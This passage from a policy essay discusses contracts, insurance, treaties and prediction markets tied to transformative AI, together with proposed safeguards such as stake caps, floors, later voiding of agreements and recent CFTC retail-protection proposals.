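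Even if nobody could affect the outcome, many people would think it wrong to make money when others die. Weyl and Posner dismiss such concerns too quickly when they call them antiquated. A person who learns of a disaster and feels pleased about her winnings has a moral failing, and a company that advertises the chance to win encourages it. Friends of the dead might also reasonably feel insulted to see strangers trading on the death toll.

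But the objection covers fewer trades than it seems to. People who buy catastrophe bonds earn high returns when disasters don't happen and can lose everything when they do. Few people would call that ghoulish, though it is also a way to make money from disasters. A homeowner who bet that the fires would spread might have been insuring her house. Colbourn's bet with Grilo raised €10,000 for a campaign against the disaster Colbourn feared. People mostly object to somebody with nothing at risk from the disaster gaining when others suffer, but in another market the same person may be taking the other side of a hedge like the homeowner's.

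Pietruska also criticizes yes-or-no contracts for encouraging people to think of a disaster as an isolated event, when it usually has a long history of bad decisions behind it. Traders in a contract on whether AI will kill 1,000 people by 2030 would be watching the death toll and the deadline. They might pay less attention to what companies were doing to make the deaths more or less likely, though a sudden rise in the price could also lead a journalist to ask about it.

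Disgust alone seems a poor reason to ban a trade that protects someone, because the ban would take away that person's protection to spare other people's feelings. It is a better reason when the trade protects nobody and the public learns nothing useful from its price.

### Permission or waiting

Many people think humanity should put off any commitment that could last for centuries until it understands its situation better. Even careful people don't yet know what resources will exist, what they will want them for, or whether the AI systems that advise them are trustworthy. They may know far more in a few years, but they can use that knowledge to decide what to do with their share of the resources only if they haven't already signed it away.

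Supporters of permitting such trades reply that waiting also restricts later choices. If the United States and China wait until one of them dominates, the loser will be unable to act on any conclusions it reaches afterward, and the winner may never reconsider its views. A treaty would leave at least two societies able to learn and change their minds.

Forethought adds a fairness argument that draws on the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 he showed that people who didn't know which position in society they would occupy, and who wanted the best average outcome for themselves, would choose the arrangement that maximized total well-being. Countries that don't know which of them will win are in a slightly similar position, and once they know, the stronger one can dictate terms. The comparison is loose, because a country with an 80% chance of winning has a good idea of where it will end up.

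People who sign too early may be bound by terms they come to hate, but if they wait too long they may have nothing left to bargain with. The two sides disagree most about which of these mistakes people could still correct. How to weigh the two risks depends on how much the agreement offers.

In Moorhouse's example, each great power values an even chance of winning the race at 100 units, and a treaty would give it 5,000. Even if a hasty treaty might contain a mistake that left both countries with 1 unit, they should sign unless they think the chance of such a mistake is above 46%. Bob gains much less from his deal with Annie, which raises his certainty equivalent only from 31.6 units to 35.5. If the deal had even a 4% chance of leaving him with 1 unit, he would do better to stay uninsured.

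Those figures reflect only the parties' own interests, and people left out of a treaty might want a much lower limit than 46%. Two friends with $100 at stake have little to lose either way and no reason to wait until people are wiser.

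## Safeguards that have been proposed

A government could allow trades on transformative AI subject to conditions. Forethought suggests several for early agreements, but acknowledges that none is foolproof and that they could prevent worthwhile deals. Financial regulators have used similar conditions for decades.

### Tests, caps and floors

A test of understanding would require people to show, before signing, that they knew what they might be giving up. Forethought would also like it to screen for good judgment, which is harder to test than knowledge. An examiner can ask Bob how much he will own if wealth grows and how much if it doesn't, but people still argue about how well a patient must understand euthanasia or organ donation before a doctor may accept her consent. An examiner who thought it foolish to swap a star for a comfortable retirement might fail everyone who sincerely wanted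 to make that trade. The test would also exclude people who do poorly in exams, including some who badly need insurance. A public agency would probably have to run it, because anyone buying claims would profit from passing every seller.

A cap on stakes limits the damage without requiring anyone to judge people's reasons for making an agreement. Forethought gives the example of a rule that nobody could stake more than 10% of the resources they eventually receive. The table shows how this cap would affect three agreements if it applied to both sides.

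| Agreement | No deal | Deal with a 10% cap | Deal without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers at even odds (certainty equivalent for each) | 100 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Bob's insurance from Annie (his certainty equivalent) | 31.6 | 32.5 | 35.5 |
| Ava's claims on totalism in a large market (average value) | 545 | 990 | 5,000 |

The great powers keep more than half of their gain, because a country left with 1 unit benefits far more from the first 1,000 units than from the next 4,000. Bob keeps less than a quarter of his, because Annie can promise him only 1 of her 10 units. Somebody would also have to keep a register of agreements to enforce the limit, because otherwise a person could sell a tenth of her future resources to each of ten buyers.

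The cap could instead limit how much anyone may own. That would stop one buyer from collecting small claims from millions of people, though it wouldn't protect a careless seller. A fair cap would also have to cover the founders of AI companies, who would probably resist it.

A floor sets an amount that nobody may fall below. With a floor of 5 units, Annie could promise Bob 5 units instead of 8. If he paid her at the same rate as before, his certainty equivalent would be 34.9, so he would keep most of his gain and she would not be left with 2 units. But a billionaire could still stake almost everything. Somebody also has to bear the loss if a person promises too much. If the government tops that person up to the floor, taxpayers pay for the recklessness. If the other party goes unpaid, as often happens in bankruptcy, Bob's insurance may fail when he needs it.

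### Expiry dates and limits on use

An expiry date helps parties whose aims may change, or whose leaders sign on the advice of AI systems they don't fully understand. But countries might race before each renewal, and private insurance has a similar problem. If Bob's cover lasts ten years, and by the ninth it is clear that wealth probably won't grow, Annie will refuse to renew. Some life insurers deal with this by letting customers renew without a new medical exam. Bob could buy a similar right, but then Annie would be bound for as long as he liked, which the expiry date was meant to prevent.

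Forethought also suggests restricting how people use what they win, for example by forbidding them to build weapons with it. This would protect outsiders only if someone could inspect the resources, which might be in another star system. It also makes little sense to forbid Ava from building weapons with units she won from Ben while he can still build them with units he already owned. A general law on weapons would protect outsiders better. For uses that people disagree about, such as filling a galaxy with happy people, a restriction might block the very use Ava made the deal for.

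### Voiding an agreement later

A court could also cancel an agreement years after the parties signed it. Courts can already do this for unconscionability, duress or mistake, but none of these grounds covers someone who simply chose badly. This is roughly the American position, and the details vary from place to place.

A contract is unconscionable if it is grossly one-sided and the weaker party had no real choice about the terms, perhaps because the other side hid them in small print. In a well-known case from 1965, a furniture store in Washington, D.C. claimed the right to take back everything a customer had bought over several years because she had missed payments on her latest purchase. An appeals court held that judges could refuse to enforce a contract that was unconscionable when the parties made it, so a price that looks terrible only in hindsight is not enough.

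Duress means that someone signed an agreement because an improper threat left her no reasonable alternative. A Russian family that sold its vouchers to buy food was under great pressure, but an American court would normally uphold such a sale unless the buyer had threatened the family.

Mistake concerns a false belief about the facts at the time of signing, usually one that both sides shared. In 1887 Michigan's supreme court held that a seller could cancel the sale of a cow that both sides had believed barren. She was pregnant and worth about ten times the price. Two years earlier, Wisconsin's supreme court had refused to let a woman cancel her sale of a stone for $1 after she learned that it was a diamond worth about $700. Neither she nor the buyer had known what it was, and she had chosen to sell it anyway.

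Most early agreements resemble the sale of the diamond, because someone who sells a claim to a star knows that its future value is uncertain. A wrong forecast does not usually count as a mistake in law.

Forethought proposes a wider ground for cancelling an agreement, which a later court or AI model could apply if a party had seriously misjudged the terms, given what was knowable at signing. The parties could name a future model to decide this, or a government could require such a clause, especially in deals over future income. Forethought calls the voluntary version an easy win, though people at most risk of signing a ruinous agreement are probably the least likely to ask for the clause. It hopes that people will become wiser during an intelligence explosion, and that AI will help judges weigh claims more fairly.

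Letting courts cancel foolish agreements is difficult because these agreements nearly always produce a loser, who has a strong incentive to claim the agreement was a mistake. Suppose 5% of agreements were foolish when signed, every loser goes to court, and the court is right 90% of the time. Of 1,000 losers, 50 made foolish agreements, and the court releases 45 of them. It also wrongly releases 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of the agreements it cancels were sound.

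If people expect courts to cancel agreements, the insurance is worth less from the start. For example, Annie might promise to pay Bob 8 units if wealth doesn't grow, but charge him 35 units instead of 30 if it does.

| What happens to the payments | Bob's certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| Bob has no insurance | 31.6 |
| Courts always enforce them | 34.2 |
| Courts cancel 30%, whoever owes them | 33.4 |
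| Courts cancel 30% of Annie's and none of Bob's | 31.3 |

Bob still gains if courts treat both debts alike, because a canceled payment only leaves him as he would be without insurance. But courts may be more lenient with Annie. She has 10 units when she owes 8, and a judge may well conclude that she was foolish to promise so much. Bob has 100 units when he owes 35, so he is unlikely to get much sympathy. If courts cancel 30% of her payments and none of his, he would do better without insurance. He could ask for a lower price, but he would still go unpaid in 30% of the cases where wealth doesn't grow.

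Courts would make fewer errors with better evidence from the time of signing. The parties could pay an independent forecaster to value what each was giving up, and let a court cancel the deal only if either received less than, say, a fifth of the value of what it gave up. The court could also have an AI model estimate these values using only documents from before the signing, but if the model was trained after the outcome, its training data might include that outcome.

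Another option is to hold the review before anyone knows the outcome, when neither side can be sure it will lose. The odds may have moved by then, so one side could still have a selfish reason to complain, but a weaker one. An early review also couldn't draw on the wisdom people gain later in the intelligence explosion, which Forethought hopes to use.

### Rules already used in finance

Wealth thresholds keep out people who can't afford to lose. Many private investments in the United States have long been open mainly to people with at least $1 million, not counting their home, or an income above $200,000. Since 2020 certain professional licenses have counted too, so there is precedent for testing understanding. But wealth is poor evidence that someone understands a contract, and a threshold of $1 million would exclude most translators who wanted to insure their income.

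Position limits restrict how much one trader can hold. PredictIt, a political prediction market, for years allowed each person to invest at most $850 in a contract. At 10 cents a share, that buys 8,500 shares, each paying $1 if the event happens, so a saboteur who could make the event certain would gain $7,650. If delaying a product launch costs him $50,000, he would need seven accounts to profit. The limit works only if the exchange checks identities. A hospital that wants $600,000 of protection would need an exemption.

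Exchanges also have to know who their customers are to keep insiders out. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed requiring exchanges to collect information on certain traders' employers and occupations, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*. Existing rules required exchanges to report identifying details only if they already kept them. An exchange that knew traders' employers could stop OpenAI's staff from betting on OpenAI's announcements, but not an engineer's roommate from doing so. A complete ban on staff trading in these markets would also prevent employees who knew no secrets from hedging.

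A cooling-off period gives a buyer time to cancel, as American consumers generally can within three business days of buying from a door-to-door seller. Such a period would suit a private sale of future wealth, but not a public market. If a contract's price is equally likely to rise or fall by 5 cents over three days, a trader who can cancel will keep the contract if the price rises and return it if the price falls, gaining 2.5 cents on average at the seller's expense. A public exchange would do better to make new customers wait before their first trade.

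### The proposal of 3 December 2026

The day before it approved its rule on event contracts, the CFTC proposed new protections for members of the public who trade derivatives. Its chairman, Michael Selig, linked the proposal to the growth of smaller contracts that attract such traders, according to CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026). The measures would apply to the exchanges that run prediction markets, although the agency's announcement did not mention those markets.

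Some of the measures concern clearinghouses, which hold traders' money and make the payments. Cryptured's *CFTC proposes rules for direct retail derivatives clearing* (2026) describes how they would work for people who deal with a clearinghouse directly:

- The clearinghouse must hold enough money to cover the most each position could lose, and can't lend to these traders.
- They must place trades through a broker, who explains the risks before the first one.
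- The clearinghouse can't use one trader's money to cover another's losses.

The proposal would also restrict advertising. According to Gayed, its targets include undisclosed promotions by influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style odds and payment by credit card. An exchange might no longer be able to show a 20-cent contract as "+400", as an American sportsbook would.

These measures would make it harder to lure people into bad trades or let them lose money they don't have, but would not stop anyone from staking all their savings. The ban on lending is narrow, because clearinghouses could still accept trades that brokers' customers make partly on credit. Some critics had already sought a stricter measure when the CFTC proposed its event-contract rule in June. They wanted it to raise the minimum age from 18 to 21, the television station KEYT reported. The December proposal would not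 cover a private bet between friends or a treaty. It is open for comment until 60 days after its official publication.

### Three cases

| Safeguard | $10,000 bet on growth | Sale of half a future windfall | Public market on deaths caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding | Costs too much | Useful | Little use |
| 10% cap | Enough by itself | Blocks good and bad sales | Little use |
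| Floor | Rarely matters | Useful if the seller is poor | Little use |
| Expiry date | Already has one | Useful if no windfall comes | Already has one |
| Limits on use | Unnecessary | Better as a general law | Unnecessary |
| Later voiding | Invites sore losers | Useful with a valuation | Impractical |
| Position limits and insider bans | Unnecessary | A limit on buyers may help | Essential |
| Cooling-off period | Harmless if short | Useful | Impractical |

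For someone with $100,000, the risk in a $10,000 bet at even odds costs about $500, so a test that took a day and had a $500 fee would cost her more than the risk. A cap of 10% of present savings would allow this bet but not a $50,000 one. The federal swap rules, read literally, would require her to have more than $10 million invested, regardless of what share she wanted to risk.

The sale of a windfall is harder to judge. Suppose she also has a 1% chance of receiving $10 million, and sells half of any windfall for its expected value of $50,000. With logarithmic utility, the sale is worth about $51,000 to her, because she gets money she can use now in exchange for a fortune she will probably never receive. A 10% cap would let her sell only a tenth of the windfall, for $10,000, and she would lose most of the benefit.

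But if informed people put her chance of the windfall at 20%, the half she sold was worth $1 million on average, and other buyers would probably have paid far more than $50,000. The cap applies equally to both sales because she sells the same share in each. An independent valuation would distinguish between them, and a month's delay before the sale became final would give her time to look for other offers. A limit on ownership would also be needed to stop a few buyers from acquiring most of the new wealth at fair prices.

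The market on deaths mainly threatens people who never trade on it, so safeguards that protect traders do little to help them. The law firm Milbank (2026) lists the risk of perverse incentives among the factors in the CFTC's June proposal. If each trader could stake at most $850, someone who bought $1 contracts at 5 cents could gain at most $16,150. That is unlikely to tempt anyone to commit mass murder, but it might tempt an official to falsify a death count. The exchange could also refuse to pay anyone who helped cause the deaths, as courts stop a murderer from collecting the victim's life insurance, but it would first have to identify those people.

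A hospital could hedge against such an accident without a public market. Cahill notes that a swap execution facility, a second kind of trading venue, could offer event contracts if only eligible contract participants could buy them. A large hospital and an insurer willing to take the other side would probably both qualify. To produce information, a public market could cover smaller and more frequent events, such as the serious AI accidents that hospitals report each year. That market would still reward anyone who caused or invented an accident, so it would need the same position limits and bans on insiders.
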